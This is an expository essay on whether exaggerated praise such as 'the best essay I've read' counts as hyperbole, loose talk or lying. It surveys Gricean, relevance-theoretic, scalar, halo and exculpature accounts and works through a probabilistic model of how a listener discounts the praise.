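# Exaggerated Praise: Figure of Speech or Lie?

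## What "the best essay I've read" can mean

Someone who tells a friend "This is the best essay I've read" is usually exaggerating, because taken literally, she claims more than she believes. Few people would call her a liar. Linguists and philosophers of language call this hyperbole, or deliberate overstatement, and study how her listener works out the milder thing she means. Philosophers who work on lying ask whether she has lied, since she has knowingly said something false, and that sounds close to what most people mean by a lie. Praise is a difficult case for both groups because someone talking about a friend's work usually wants to be kind as well as accurate.

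### Five readings of one sentence

The words alone do not show what the friend means. She may mean literally that she has thought over the essays she has read and ranks this one first. If she has read four hundred, liking even one of the others better makes her wrong. But somebody who reads few essays, or who has just read an extraordinary one, can say it and be right.

She may also be ranking the essay within a group she doesn't mention. A teacher halfway through a pile of coursework who says "This is the best essay I've read" most likely means the best this term, and a student who knows about the pile will understand it that way. Her claim is still a ranking and could still be wrong, but it covers far fewer essays.

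She may instead be exaggerating, and mean that the essay is very good. Wiegmann and Willemsen (2017), in *How the truth can make a great lie*, give a very similar sentence, about the best cake the speaker has ever eaten, as an obvious example of hyperbole. They observe that people immediately infer what the speaker means.

In some settings the remark is a polite formula and is hardly about the essay. The linguist Marina Terkourafi (2018), in *Lying and Politeness*, describes the Persian practice of *taarof*, a ritual courtesy. Two close friends come home from an evening out, and one invites the other in, although both know the invitation isn't meant to be accepted. "I am your slave" is an ordinary phrase in such an exchange. The speaker is conveying respect and goodwill, and a listener who checked the phrase for accuracy would misunderstand it. Guests at a book launch who each tell the author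 that the book is marvellous may be doing something similar.

The last possibility is that the friend thinks the essay is poor and does not want the writer to know. Terkourafi's examples of such praise are telling a friend that we like her new haircut when we do not, and telling a host that we like food we can barely swallow.

The polite formula and the disbelieved compliment are hard to tell apart from outside, and Terkourafi treats both as white lies. She separates white lies from real ones by what happens if the listener sees through them. A real liar has to hide her intention to say something untrue, or the lie fails. Someone who tells a white lie can survive discovery, and may even seem kinder for it, because the listener sees that she went out of her way to make him feel good. This account fits *taarof* well but praise for an essay less well, because a writer who wants an opinion before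 he submits his work gains little from a kindness he can see through. Asking the friend "Do you really mean it?" will not help him much either, since, as Terkourafi notes, a speaker challenged over a white lie is supposed to insist that she meant it.

It is hard to say how often people talk like this. In a 1975 study by Turner and colleagues, which Terkourafi cites, participants rated only 38.5% of their own statements in casual conversation as completely honest. Terkourafi infers that a good two thirds of everyday conversation consists of falsehoods of various degrees. That inference is hasty, because a statement can also be less than completely honest when the speaker rounds a number or leaves something out, and the figure doesn't separate these cases from compliments the speaker doesn't believe.

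### The vocabulary

The *literal content* of an utterance is what the words mean at face value; much of the literature calls it "what is said". A gardener who announces "I've got tomatoes coming out of my ears" has uttered a sentence whose literal content is a medical curiosity. What she wants her neighbour to believe, that she has had a great crop, is the *intended content*. (The example is the philosopher Jennifer Saul's; Viebahn, in *What does it take to tell a lie?*, discusses it at length.)

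An *implicature* is something that a speaker communicates without saying it. If someone asks a colleague whether he is coming to the pub and he answers "I've got an early train tomorrow", she understands that he is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* includes damning with faint praise among the familiar cases. For example, a reviewer who remarks only that an essay is neatly typed implies that it isn't good. Philosophers call the colleague's implicature *additive* because he communicates his refusal in addition to the fact that he has an early train. The gardener's implicature is *substitutional* because she means that she has a great crop instead of the literal claim about her ears.

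The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) describes *assertion* as the act of claiming that something is the case, as when a driver reports a traffic jam on Brooklyn Bridge. A speaker who asserts something takes on responsibility for the claim, which is called *commitment*. *The definition of assertion*, by the philosopher Neri Marsili, divides this responsibility into two parts. A woman who tells the other guests that Prospero has brought some Prosecco has accountability, meaning that she is open to criticism if he has brought none. She also has discursive responsibility, meaning that if a guest asks "Is that true?", she has to respond by giving reasons, pointing to whoever told her, or taking the claim back. A guess binds the speaker less. If she only guesses that Luca kissed Mara last night, a listener may ask what makes her think so, but it would be odd to demand to know whether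 she really knows it.

Marsili's challenges help show what a friend commits herself to when she calls an essay the best she has read. If she was exaggerating and the writer replies, "Better than anything by Orwell?", the question is out of place, and she will probably laugh and say that he knows what she means. According to Marsili, a challenge may be out of place because the speaker has already met her duty to defend the claim, as when the answer is plain to everyone, or because she never took on that duty. The second reason seems to apply to the Orwell question. But if he asks, "Is it really that good?", she has a duty to answer. By this test, she has committed herself to the essay's being very good but not to its being the best she has read. Marsili adds, however, that to assert something, a speaker must also explicitly present it as true. Theorists of lying disagree about whether someone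 who says "best" explicitly presents "very good" as true.

*Hyperbole* is deliberate, recognisable overstatement on a scale, used to convey an evaluation or a feeling, as when a host with a full fridge says "There's tons of food left." Carston and Wearing (2015), in *Hyperbolic language and its relation to metaphor and irony*, stress that the overstatement is unconcealed, and Nouwen, in *Meiosis and hyperbole as scalar phenomena*, stresses that the speaker does not intend to deceive. Linguists disagree about how listeners get from "tons" to "plenty". *Loose talk* is also strictly false, but it is close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand, as when someone says "Fred arrived at nine o'clock" and he actually arrived at two minutes past. For ordinary purposes, a listener can take "nine o'clock" literally without harm, but a guest who takes "tons" literally has misunderstood the host.

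### Lying and misleading

Most theorists hold that lying requires, at least, asserting something one believes to be false. Misleading, as the term is used here, is trying to convey something one believes to be false without asserting it. Viebahn gives the standard example. A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows that he died shortly afterwards. To spare the mother this news, the doctor can answer "He's fine" or "I saw him yesterday and he was fine."

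Viebahn reports that most theorists and most ordinary speakers would say the doctor lies with "He's fine" and only misleads with the longer answer. Her motive and the belief she hopes to give the woman are the same either way. But if a colleague accuses her of lying, only the longer answer lets her reply, without contradicting herself, that she never claimed the son was fine, just that he had been fine when she saw him.

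The friend with a low opinion of the essay could also say "I read it in one sitting," which may be true, and let the writer draw a flattering conclusion. If she says "This is the best essay I've read," she can't defend what she said as literally true, as the doctor can. If she disbelieves the milder claim as well, she has no true claim to fall back on.

Ordinary judgements about lying are less clear-cut than the doctor's case suggests. Wiegmann and Willemsen gave participants in the United Kingdom a story about Jane, whose jealous partner Peter asks whether she saw her ex-fiancé Steven that day. She answers, "Steven has been sick the whole week." This is true, but Steven had come to work anyway, and she had had coffee with him. Of 104 participants, 84 agreed that Jane lied. They could only agree or disagree, and Wiegmann and Willemsen note that some may have agreed in order to express disapproval.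 Even so, 81% is high for a speaker who said nothing false, and many participants evidently did not think that a true sentence was much of a defence.

### False without deceiving

The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian wrote in *Institutio Oratoria* that hyperbole "lies, though without any intention to deceive" (Harold Edgeworth Butler's translation). He thought it pardonable because the speaker does not definitely assert what is not so. Everybody exaggerates, he added, peasants included, because people are born with a passion for stretching the facts. He even called hyperbole a virtue when the subject is out of the ordinary and plain words would fall short of it. But he warned that every hyperbole involves something incredible, and that an orator who loses his sense of proportion will meet disbelief or unwanted laughter.

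In *On Benefits*, Seneca explains hyperbole through a rule that people who do favours must forget what they gave. Nobody can forget on command, and Seneca admits that the rule is an overstatement, meaning only that the giver should not go around talking about the gift. A teacher who doubts his pupils asks for more than he needs so that they will do as much as he needs. Seneca generalises from this to all hyperbole, whose purpose is "to arrive at the truth by falsehood". The speaker exaggerates because she expects the listener to discount what she says. Praise may well work similarly if a friend suspects that "good" will sound lukewarm and says "best" to convey "very good". But Seneca's main case is a command, and half obeying a command is different from half believing a compliment.

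Thomas Aquinas, in the question on *Lying* in his *Summa Theologiae*, would not accept Quintilian's excuse as it stands. For Aquinas, a speaker lies when she intends to state what she thinks is false. An intention to deceive completes the lie but is not required for it. A joking lie is therefore still a lie, even if it fools no one and was never meant to. Aquinas considers the objection that the hyperbole in Scripture shows some falsehoods to be innocent. He answers that hyperbole and other figures of speech should not be classed with joking lies because, as Augustine argued, someone who speaks figuratively states what the audience ought to take the figure to mean.

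On that account, the friend who says "best" to mean "very good" has stated that the essay is very good. If she believes this, her words match what she thinks. If she does not, she has used a figure of speech to state something she thinks is false, although Aquinas, who is discussing Scripture, does not draw this conclusion. Quintilian's defence does not help her, because it covers only the ranking, which she never wanted the writer to believe. Aquinas also adopts Augustine's list of eight kinds of lie, which includes the lie told from an excessive desire to please. He judges it less grave than a lie that does harm, but still a sin.

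The Roman examples describe impossible things. Seneca quotes a poet on a whiteness that shamed the snow, and Quintilian quotes Virgil on a runner who could cross a field of standing corn without bruising an ear. An audience therefore knows at once to look for another meaning. But the friend's sentence could be literally true, since some essay has to be the best one the friend has read. The writer cannot tell from the words alone whether the friend means them literally, is exaggerating a sincere opinion, or has no sincere opinion behind them.

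Two questions remain. The first is whether the friend is answerable for the ranking, the milder claim that the essay is very good, or only a show of goodwill. The second is whether the writer can identify that claim. To do so, he must work out how large a *discount* to apply, meaning how far to scale down her words before believing them.

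## How a listener scales an exaggeration down

Linguists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of how a writer who hears "This is the best essay I've read" interprets it as something like "very good". They disagree about what prompts him to look for a milder claim, and most of the accounts are vague about how much milder that claim is.

### Openly breaking a rule

In his 1967 lectures, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation cooperate by following certain rules, which he called maxims. Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, quote the ones about truth, which tell a speaker to try to make her contribution true and, in particular, not to say what she believes to be false. A liar breaks this rule secretly, while a novelist suspends it with her readers' knowledge. Someone who uses a figure of speech breaks it openly while still trying to convey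 something true, which Grice called flouting the maxim.

Suppose the writer knows that his friend has read hundreds of essays. He doubts that she ranks his first, and she can expect him to. Since she isn't hiding the falsehood, he concludes that she isn't trying to deceive him and looks for something true she might want him to believe. On Grice's account, as Wilson and Sperber explain it, a speaker who uses hyperbole implies a weaker version of what she says. "You're a genius" would convey "You're very clever", and "the best essay I've read" would convey that the essay is very good.

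The genius example works because both people know that the speaker doesn't consider the listener a genius. The writer rarely knows anything so definite about his friend's ranking. Grice's account also doesn't settle which weaker claim the writer should choose, because "very good", "good" and "better than I feared" are all weaker than "best".

Nemesi (2004), in *What discourse goals can be accomplished by the use of hyperbole?*, points out that Grice's example of hyperbole was "Every nice girl loves a sailor", and that he never spelled out what it implies. Replacing "every" with "many" seems to give the implied meaning. But if a sailor says it to a nice girl, Nemesi notes, he is probably hinting that she should like him. The friend's praise may also carry a hint, such as that the writer should stop revising and hand the essay in. The writer won't find that hint by moving down a scale from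 "best".

Wilson and Sperber think the account also has a deeper fault, which is that the word "say" is ambiguous. If saying something only means expressing it, the friend has broken the rule, and the writer doesn't undo the breach by finding a milder claim behind her words. If saying something means asserting it, she only made as if to say that the essay was the best she had read, so she has broken no rule about truth and the writer has no breach to explain.

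Wilson and Sperber consider a repair to Grice's account. A friend who has asserted nothing has given the writer no information, which breaks other maxims, so the writer might look for an implied claim. They reply that Grice also wanted speakers to be clear, and "It's very good" is clearer than "It's the best I've read." The friend might avoid the clearer sentence for fear of sounding lukewarm, but that reason doesn't come from Grice's maxims.

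### Stopping at the first relevant reading

Wilson and Sperber drop the rule altogether. They argue that listeners expect what a speaker says to be relevant, not literally true. By relevant they mean that it lets listeners draw enough worthwhile conclusions to justify the effort of understanding it. A listener considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is as relevant as he expected.

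Suppose the writer has to decide whether to submit the essay. When his friend says "best", he concludes that she enjoyed it, that the argument convinced her and that he can submit it. All of this follows just as well if the essay is merely very good, so he stops there without asking whether she prefers it to everything by Orwell. On Grice's account he has to notice that the ranking is false before he looks for a milder meaning, but on this one he may never consider the ranking.

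Wilson and Sperber therefore make the discount depend on what the listener needs to know. If the friend is editing an anthology and has room for one more essay, her ranking matters to the writer, and he has reason to take "best" more strictly. In *A Deflationary Account of Metaphors*, Sperber and Wilson extend the idea to all figurative language. They place literal, loose, hyperbolic and metaphorical interpretations on a continuum and hold that listeners arrive at all of them in the same way. In *Loose Talk*, they had earlier objected to Grice's treating figures of speech as departures from a norm, because metaphor is so common in ordinary conversation that a long stretch of strictly literal talk would be more unusual.

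The philosopher David Lewis tried to save truthfulness by treating the scaled-down meaning of an exaggeration as part of the language. On his view, an English sentence can have a figurative meaning as well as a literal one, so a friend who exaggerates is being truthful in English even though she isn't being literally truthful. Wilson and Sperber object that nobody has written down the rules that would generate these extra meanings, and that figurative readings depend too much on context for such rules to work. The word "best" seems to support them, since it may mean "good enough to pass" when a friend is reassuring a student who expects to fail, and "outstanding" when a demanding teacher says it.

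Grice's account and this one both usually predict that the writer will arrive at "very good", so ordinary cases can't decide between them. A better test would compare two writers who have equally strong grounds for thinking that the friend doesn't mean the ranking, but only one of whom has a stake in it, like the anthology. If the discount depends on evident falsehood, both should scale her words down equally. If it depends on relevance, the writer with a stake in the ranking should stay closer to "best". A follower of Grice could still explain a difference by his maxim of relevance, but would have to admit that the maxim of truthfulness didn't explain it.

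According to *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van Der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002), someone whose watch reads 3:08 is likely to say that it is 3:10, because people tend to give the most relevant answer rather than a strictly accurate one. This is some evidence against the idea that speakers always aim at literal truth. It is weaker evidence about praise, because rounding is loose talk and leaves the listener nothing to scale down.

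### Points on a scale

If Sperber and Wilson are right about the continuum, "This is the best essay I've read" works in the same way as "This essay is a cathedral." Rubio-Fernández, Wearing and Carston (2015) tested this claim in *Metaphor and hyperbole*. In their view, a metaphor shifts a word's meaning along several dimensions at once, so a writer who hears "cathedral" has to work out whether his friend means that the essay is grand, intricate or slow to finish. Hyperbole shifts the meaning along a single dimension that the word already has. "Best" is already about quality, so the writer only needs to decide how far to scale it down. They concluded that people interpret metaphor and hyperbole differently, although both are loose uses of language.

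Carston and Wearing, whom Popa-Wyatt quotes in *Hyperbolic Figures*, also explain that hyperbole expresses an evaluation. The speaker finds the situation to have "(much) more of some property than she expected or wanted". The friend therefore conveys that the essay is good and also that it is better than she expected.

Popa-Wyatt (2020), in *Mind the gap*, objects that Carston and Wearing give no method for working out how far down the scale to go. She finds a better one in the work of the philosopher Kendall Walton, who uses three points on the scale. Suppose someone sees a dozen police officers in a street that normally has one or two at most, and tells her companion, "There are hundreds of cops out there." The speaker wants to deny that there are only the usual few, which Walton calls the salient contrast. She says "hundreds" but means "quite a few", which lies between "hundreds" and the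 contrast. For Walton, an utterance is hyperbole when what the speaker says is further from the contrast than what she means.

"Best" is at the top of the scale of how good the essay could be. If the friend wants to deny that the essay is run-of-the-mill, the writer should take "best" to mean better than run-of-the-mill but short of the best. If he has just told her that it is a disaster, she may only want to deny that, and then "best" could mean that it is perfectly all right.

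Nobody needs to have the contrast in mind beforehand. Walton (2017), in an erratum to *Meiosis, hyperbole, irony*, discusses a remark about a tsunami. The people in the conversation may not have been thinking about tsunamis, but once the speaker mentions one, they can tell what she wants to rule out. Similarly, a writer who has never wondered how his essay compares with others can tell from the word "best" that his friend doesn't think it ordinary.

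Nouwen formally defines Walton's idea in terms of what people expected, what is actually the case and what the speaker says. In his example, a host invites sixty people to a housewarming party and expects about thirty. Fifty-eight come, and when he worries that the party was a failure, a guest tells him, "There were a hundred people in your living room." This is hyperbole because more people came than expected, and her figure goes well beyond the actual number in the same direction. If only twenty had come and the host were boasting of his success, the same sentence would be mockery, because attendance would have fallen below the expectation while her figure was still above it.

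Nouwen distinguishes mockery from praise by adding "Not!" to the end of the sentence. A speaker can say "There were a hundred people in your living room! ... Not!" and still be mocking. Someone who means to praise a baker cannot add "Not!" to "That was the best cake I've ever had", because that turns the compliment into an insult.

A friend who secretly thinks the essay is below average but calls it the best she has read isn't using hyperbole as Nouwen defines it, if we treat her opinion as the facts. Her opinion is below the norm and her words are far above it, a pattern Nouwen finds in mockery. Unlike a mocker, though, she hides her opinion. The writer can't uncover it by scaling down her praise, because a listener who assumes hyperbole will still conclude that the essay is above average.

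Popa-Wyatt replaces Walton's contrast with what people would normally expect, hope for or want in the circumstances. She allows that the change may be only in terminology, but it matters when the writer fears a disaster and everybody else expects competent work. "Best" may mean "competent" if it only denies his fear, but it has to mean something better if it is measured against the general expectation. Asking listeners what they took "best" to mean in such a case would show which contrast they use.

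Popa-Wyatt's main addition is that a speaker expresses stronger feeling the further the words are from what people expected. "Thousands of cops" therefore conveys more surprise than "hundreds", and "the best essay anyone has ever written" conveys more excitement than "the best essay I've read". But Popa-Wyatt also holds that an exaggeration has to be believable as a measure of the thing described. A small boy can complain that his slice of cake is tiny, but the complaint fails if he calls it a grain of sand.

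Frequent use can also weaken an exaggeration. In an earlier draft of *Mind the Gap*, Popa-Wyatt gives the example of "anytime", which people say when someone thanks them for help, even if they don't want to help again. If the friend calls every film, meal and essay the best ever, a writer who knows her habits should infer very little excitement from the phrase.

On all of these accounts, the friend means that the writer's work is better than expected but not as good as she says. That covers everything from slightly above average to second best. To narrow the range, he needs to know how likely each possibility was before she spoke.

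### A model of the discount

*Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) presents a mathematical model of how listeners use that kind of knowledge. Its examples are prices, such as a buyer's claim that an electric kettle cost 10,000 dollars. The model has a speaker and two listeners, each easiest to understand in terms of the one before.

A *literal listener* takes the words at face value. If the buyer says the kettle cost 10,000 dollars, he believes her. He also knows how people feel about prices, so he concludes that she almost certainly thinks it was too expensive.

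A *speaker* chooses her words with this literal listener in mind. She may want to convey the price, her feeling about it, or both. If she wants to convey only her feeling, she doesn't care what he believes about the price, so "10,000 dollars" suits her well even though it is false. She is more likely to choose words that serve her goal better and take less effort, though she doesn't always choose the best ones.

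A *reasoning listener* hears the words and works backwards. He doesn't know the price, the speaker's feeling or her goal, so he considers every combination. He asks how likely each price and feeling was before she spoke, and how likely a speaker in that position would have been to use those words. In symbols:

L₁(s, a | u) ∝ Σ_g P(s) · P(a | s) · P(g) · S₁(u | s, a, g)

Here *s* is the real price, *a* the feeling, *u* the words and *g* the goal. S₁ is the probability that the speaker would choose those words, L₁ is what the reasoning listener ends up believing, and the sum runs over the possible goals. The sign ∝ means the listener must rescale the results to add up to one. When he hears "10,000 dollars", he concludes that the kettle probably cost much less and that the buyer thinks it cost too much.

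Kao and colleagues tested the model on kettles, watches and laptops, using participants recruited online. They first measured the background knowledge the model needs. Thirty participants rated how likely people were to pay various prices for each item, from about $50 to about $10,000. A second set of ratings, also from thirty participants, covered how likely a buyer was to find each price expensive.

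In the main experiment, 120 participants read short scenes. In one, for example, a friend asks Bob whether the watch he bought was expensive, and Bob answers, "It cost 1,000 dollars." Participants then rated how likely the watch was to have cost each of ten amounts. The more unusual the stated price was for the item, the more likely participants were to think the real price was lower. Across all combinations of stated and real price, the correlation between the model's probabilities and the participants' ratings was 0.968, where 1 is a perfect match.

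Another 160 participants learned both the real price and the price that the buyer stated, and rated how likely he was to think the item too expensive. For the same real price, they gave higher ratings if he had exaggerated. This supports Popa-Wyatt's view that exaggeration conveys feeling beyond what the facts convey, although Kao and colleagues did not set out to test her theory. The correlation between the model and the ratings was lower here, at 0.775. The ratings were also noisier, with a correlation of only 0.833 between one half of the participants and the other.

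Kao and colleagues adjusted two numbers in the model to fit the data. One was the extra effort of saying an awkward figure like 1,001, and the other corrected for people's reluctance to use the ends of a rating scale. These adjustments improved the fit somewhat, but the model also needed its assumptions about speakers' goals and likely prices. When the speaker's only possible goal was to convey the price, the modelled listener took every statement literally. When every price was equally likely beforehand, the model no longer matched how participants scaled exaggerations down.

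The model doesn't settle the dispute between Grice and his critics, because it partly fits each side. The model's speaker follows no rule against falsehood and only tries to be informative about whatever she wants to convey, which is close to Wilson and Sperber's view. But the reasoning starts from a listener who takes the words literally, and Wilson and Sperber give literal meaning no role in understanding. Kao and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis about what listeners work out, so its good fit doesn't show that people first interpret the words literally.

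The experiment also differs from praise in two ways. First, Bob's friend had asked whether the item was expensive, which invited Bob's opinion. A writer who asks what a friend thought of his essay also invites an opinion, but unprompted praise may work differently. Second, the only feeling Kao and colleagues studied was displeasure at the price. They chose it because earlier research suggested that people exaggerate more often to express negative attitudes than positive ones. Positive exaggeration is still fairly common, however. Nemesi describes a 1997 study in which Sell and colleagues filmed parents playing with preschool children. The parents used dozens of hyperboles, such as "The tallest bunny I've ever seen", mostly to encourage and praise the children.

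### The calculation for praise

Kao and colleagues note that the feeling in their model could be some other attitude, so the same steps work for an essay. Suppose, for illustration, that a friend has read a writer's essay, which must be ordinary, good or the best she has read. Before she speaks, the writer thinks the probabilities of these are 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. He thinks the chance that she is pleased is 0.1 if the essay is ordinary, 0.5 if it is good and 0.9 if it is the best. She can say "ordinary", "good" or "best", all with the same effort, and is equally likely to want to convey the essay's quality, her feeling about it, or both. Before she says anything, he therefore puts the chance that she is pleased at 0.07 + 0.145 + 0.009, or about 0.22.

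A literal listener who hears "best" believes that the essay is the best she has read, and he gives a probability of 0.9 that she is pleased. That probability is 0.5 if he hears "good" and 0.1 if he hears "ordinary".

A friend who is pleased and wants to convey only that chooses each word in proportion to the probability the literal listener would then give to her being pleased. Those probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three words, which add up to 1.5, so she says "best" with probability 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. A friend who isn't pleased, and wants to convey that, says "best" with probability 0.1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.067. A friend who wants to convey the quality, alone or together with her feeling, says "best" only if the essay really is the best she has read.

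The writer weights each row in the table by multiplying its probability before she spoke by the sum of the three chances that she would say "best". He can ignore the probabilities of the goals because they are all equal.

| Essay | Friend pleased? | Probability before she speaks | Says "best" to convey quality | Says "best" to convey feeling | Says "best" to convey both | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
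| Ordinary | Yes | 0.070 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0420 |
| Ordinary | No | 0.630 | 0 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.0420 |
| Good | Yes | 0.145 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0870 |
| Good | No | 0.145 | 0 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.0097 |
| Best | Yes | 0.009 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.0234 |
| Best | No | 0.001 | 1 | 0.067 | 1 | 0.0021 |

The weights add up to about 0.206. Dividing by this total gives a probability of 0.41 that the essay is ordinary, 0.47 that it is good and 0.12 that it is the best she has read. The three rows in which she is pleased add up to 0.152, so the probability that she is pleased is now 0.74.

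Her praise has therefore given the writer more information about her feeling than about the essay. The chance that she is pleased has risen from 0.22 to 0.74. The chance that his essay really is the best she has read has risen twelvefold, but only to about one in eight. He can also work out what she was probably trying to do by adding up the weights for each goal separately. The probability that she wanted to convey only her feeling is 0.90.

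If she had said "good" instead, the same calculation would give a probability of 0.40 that she is pleased, compared with 0.74 after "best". But the probability that the essay is at least good would be 0.74, compared with 0.59 after "best". With these numbers, a writer who wants to know whether his essay is any good learns more from "good" than from "best".

The discount also depends heavily on how likely the ranking was beforehand. Suppose the friend has read few essays, and the writer's starting probabilities are 0.60 for ordinary, 0.30 for good and 0.10 for best. If her words and possible goals are the same as before, the probability that she means "best" literally is 0.60 after she says it.

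The 0.41 probability of an ordinary essay fits poorly with the scale accounts, on which an exaggerated "best" has to mean something better than expected. Half of it comes from friends who are pleased with an ordinary essay, which does happen. The other half comes from friends who aren't pleased and want to convey that, but say "best" anyway because the speaker in the model sometimes chooses an ineffective word. If the speaker always chose the most effective word, the probability of an ordinary essay would fall to 0.29, that of a good one would rise to 0.59, and the probability that she is pleased would be 0.99.

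This version leaves out a lot. The friend can't say "very good" or "I loved it", although either might convey what she wants without exaggeration, and allowing them would change how often she says "best". She can only be pleased or not, so the writer can't tell mild pleasure from delight or learn that the essay surprised her. "Best" always means the best of everything she has read, although she may mean only the best this term.

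The model's most serious omission for praise is kindness. Every speaker in it wants the listener to form a true belief about the essay, her own feeling, or both. After hearing "best", the writer still thinks there is a 0.26 chance that his friend isn't pleased, but nearly all of that comes from friends who tried to convey their disappointment and chose the wrong word. The model doesn't include a disappointed friend who says "best" to cheer him up. Including her would lower the 0.74 chance that his friend is pleased, by an amount that depends on how often the writer's friends do this.

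## Loose talk and unstated comparison groups

A friend who says "This is the best essay I've read" may be saying something true, or so nearly true that the difference doesn't matter. "I've read" may cover fewer essays than it seems to, or she may be using "best" roughly, for an essay that is among the best. Theories of exaggeration start from a different case, in which the friend's words go well beyond what she believes.

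### Which essays count

When a teacher says "Everyone is here, let's begin", listeners normally count the sentence as true if everyone enrolled in the class is present. The linguist Peter Lasersohn (1999) uses this example in *Pragmatic Halos* to explain that listeners judge such a sentence against a group that the situation supplies, not against everyone in the universe.

"Best" also needs a comparison group, which may be limited by kind, such as essays by students, or by time. Lasersohn mentions a well-known example from the linguist Barbara Partee, "I didn't turn off the stove." Someone who says this on the way to the airport means that she didn't turn it off before leaving, not that she has never turned off a stove. The teacher marking coursework limits "I've read" to this term in the same way.

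She hasn't exaggerated, so the student doesn't need to discount her praise, but he does need to know which essays she is comparing his with. The best of thirty weak essays may still be weak, so a true ranking within a small group can be weaker praise than an exaggeration. If he doesn't know about the pile of coursework, he might assume that she is exaggerating and conclude that his essay is very good, when she only meant that the others were worse.

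### Near enough to the best

A friend who uses "best" roughly is talking loosely. In Lasersohn's example of loose talk, someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock when she arrived fifteen seconds after three. He thinks a listener who complained about the difference would be right, strictly speaking, but unreasonable.

Lasersohn proposes a way to determine how near to the truth a loose statement must come. Each expression has a *halo*, a set containing the thing it stands for and other things that differ from it only in ways people can ignore in the context. The halo of "three o'clock" might contain that instant and the times within half a minute of it. A sentence is close enough to true if it is true for at least one member of the halo. If Mary arrived at one of those nearby times, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is false but close enough to true.

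Some words, which Lasersohn calls *slack regulators*, shrink the halo. "Exactly three o'clock" refers to the same instant as "three o'clock", but its halo may extend only a few seconds either way, which leaves Mary's arrival outside it. Lasersohn also counts "all" and "perfectly" as slack regulators.

Suppose the friend has read four hundred essays and would rank this one third. If nobody cares about the difference between first and third, the halo of "best" includes third place, and she can call the essay the best she has read. The word "best" helps the writer see that she is speaking roughly. Hoek (2018), in *Conversational Exculpature*, observes that people can say "It's four o'clock" when they know it is 3:58, but that "It is three fifty-seven" would be misleading, even though it is closer to the actual time. "Third best" also sounds exact, since nobody would say it without having counted.

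How much a speaker can ignore depends on what people need to know. Lasersohn describes attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. They can treat the townspeople as asleep if a few insomniacs are up at home, but not if a few lookouts are awake. Likewise, third place is near enough to first when the writer wants encouragement, but not when the friend has room for only one more essay in her anthology.

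The word "best" seems to keep its strict meaning even when people use it roughly, so reading it as "among the best" does not seem to make the friend's praise true. Lasersohn points out that "Although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" is contradictory, but replacing "the townspeople" with "more or less all the townspeople" removes the contradiction. The same happens with praise. "Although this is the best essay I've read, I've read two better ones" is contradictory, while "Although this is among the best essays I've read, I've read two better ones" is fine.

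Bolinger and Sandgren, in *Strictly Speaking*, question the assumption that the strictest interpretation of a word like "flat" or "empty" has a special claim to be the right one. If they are right, a rough use of "best" may not be false. Even if it is false, the friend need not be lying, since Lasersohn holds that many loose statements are "neither lies nor mistakes".

Lasersohn also distinguishes loose talk from cases with an unstated group. On the view he rejects, "the townspeople" leaves out the insomniacs just as "everyone" leaves out people who aren't in the class. His counterexample is a gambler who says, "If I lose the money, I'll meet you back here at 2:00." The gambler means to include the case in which he has a few pennies left, but he hasn't left any particular pennies out of "the money". Similarly, the teacher can say exactly which essays she means, but a friend who speaks roughly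 may feel sure that she has read one or two better essays without being able to say which. The friend therefore can't be ranking this essay within a group that excludes them.

### Subtracting a pretence

Lasersohn's account has trouble with denials. Hoek, who credits the point to the philosopher Sam Carter, considers someone who says "Rob is not six foot one" when Rob is a tiny fraction of an inch over that height. The sentence is literally true, yet in ordinary conversation it would be wrong. Under Lasersohn's rule, the sentence is acceptable whatever Rob's height, because the halo always contains some height that Rob doesn't have. By the same rule, a friend could say "This isn't the best essay I've read" about her favourite essay, because the essay isn't in second place. *Pragmatic halos meet optimality theory*, a paper forthcoming in *Linguistics and Philosophy*, proposes a repair in which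 listeners compare the halo of what the speaker said with the halos of what she could have said instead.

Hoek proposes a different mechanism, which he calls *conversational exculpature*. An implicature of the additive kind gives the speaker a further commitment, while an exculpature releases her from one. His main example is a remark by Nina, who is telling a story about her friend Ellen: "Ellen wore the same type of hat as Sherlock Holmes." Holmes doesn't exist, but Nina's listeners learn something true about Ellen. Hoek explains how in terms of four things:

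1. The literal content is that Ellen's hat was of the same type as Holmes's.
2. Nina speaks as if the Holmes stories were true, and in them he wears a deerstalker. This is the background pretence.
3. The question under discussion is what Ellen wore. Given the pretence, the literal content settles it, because Ellen must have worn a deerstalker.
4. Listeners keep that answer and drop the rest, including the existence of Holmes.

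Hoek sets three conditions. The message must be entirely about the question, and it must agree with the literal content in every situation where the pretence holds. The pretence must also leave every answer to the question open, so that the answer comes from what Nina says about Ellen and not from the Holmes stories alone.

Hoek doesn't discuss praise, but his mechanism can apply to it. Suppose the writer asks his friend "Should I submit this?" and she replies "It's the best essay I've read." A suitable pretence would be that the best essay she has read is worth submitting and no other essay is. She doesn't believe this, but she can talk as if she did. The table shows the four possible situations.

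| Is it the best she has read? | Should he submit it? | Does the pretence hold? | Her literal claim | Her message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | True | True |
| No | No | Yes | False | False |
| No | Yes | No | False | True |
| Yes | No | No | True | False |

In the two situations where the pretence holds, the essay is either both "best" and "worth submitting" or neither. The writer therefore takes her to mean that he should submit it, and he applies that message to the other situations too. In the third row, which is the ordinary case, the essay isn't her favourite but is good enough to submit, so her literal claim is false and her message is true.

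The fourth row is less obvious. If she has read only a few dreadful essays, his may be the best of them and still not be worth submitting. Her literal claim would then be true, but her advice would be bad. This is why Hoek denies that such messages are always weakened versions of the literal content. The message in the Holmes example doesn't follow from the literal content either, since Holmes could have worn a sombrero.

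If the writer instead asks "Did you enjoy it?", the pretence becomes that she enjoys only the best essay she has read, and the same four steps lead to the message that she enjoyed his. She may have enjoyed a funny essay that ignores the set question, even though he would be unwise to submit it. Her sentence would then convey something true in answer to "Did you enjoy it?" but something false in answer to "Should I submit this?"

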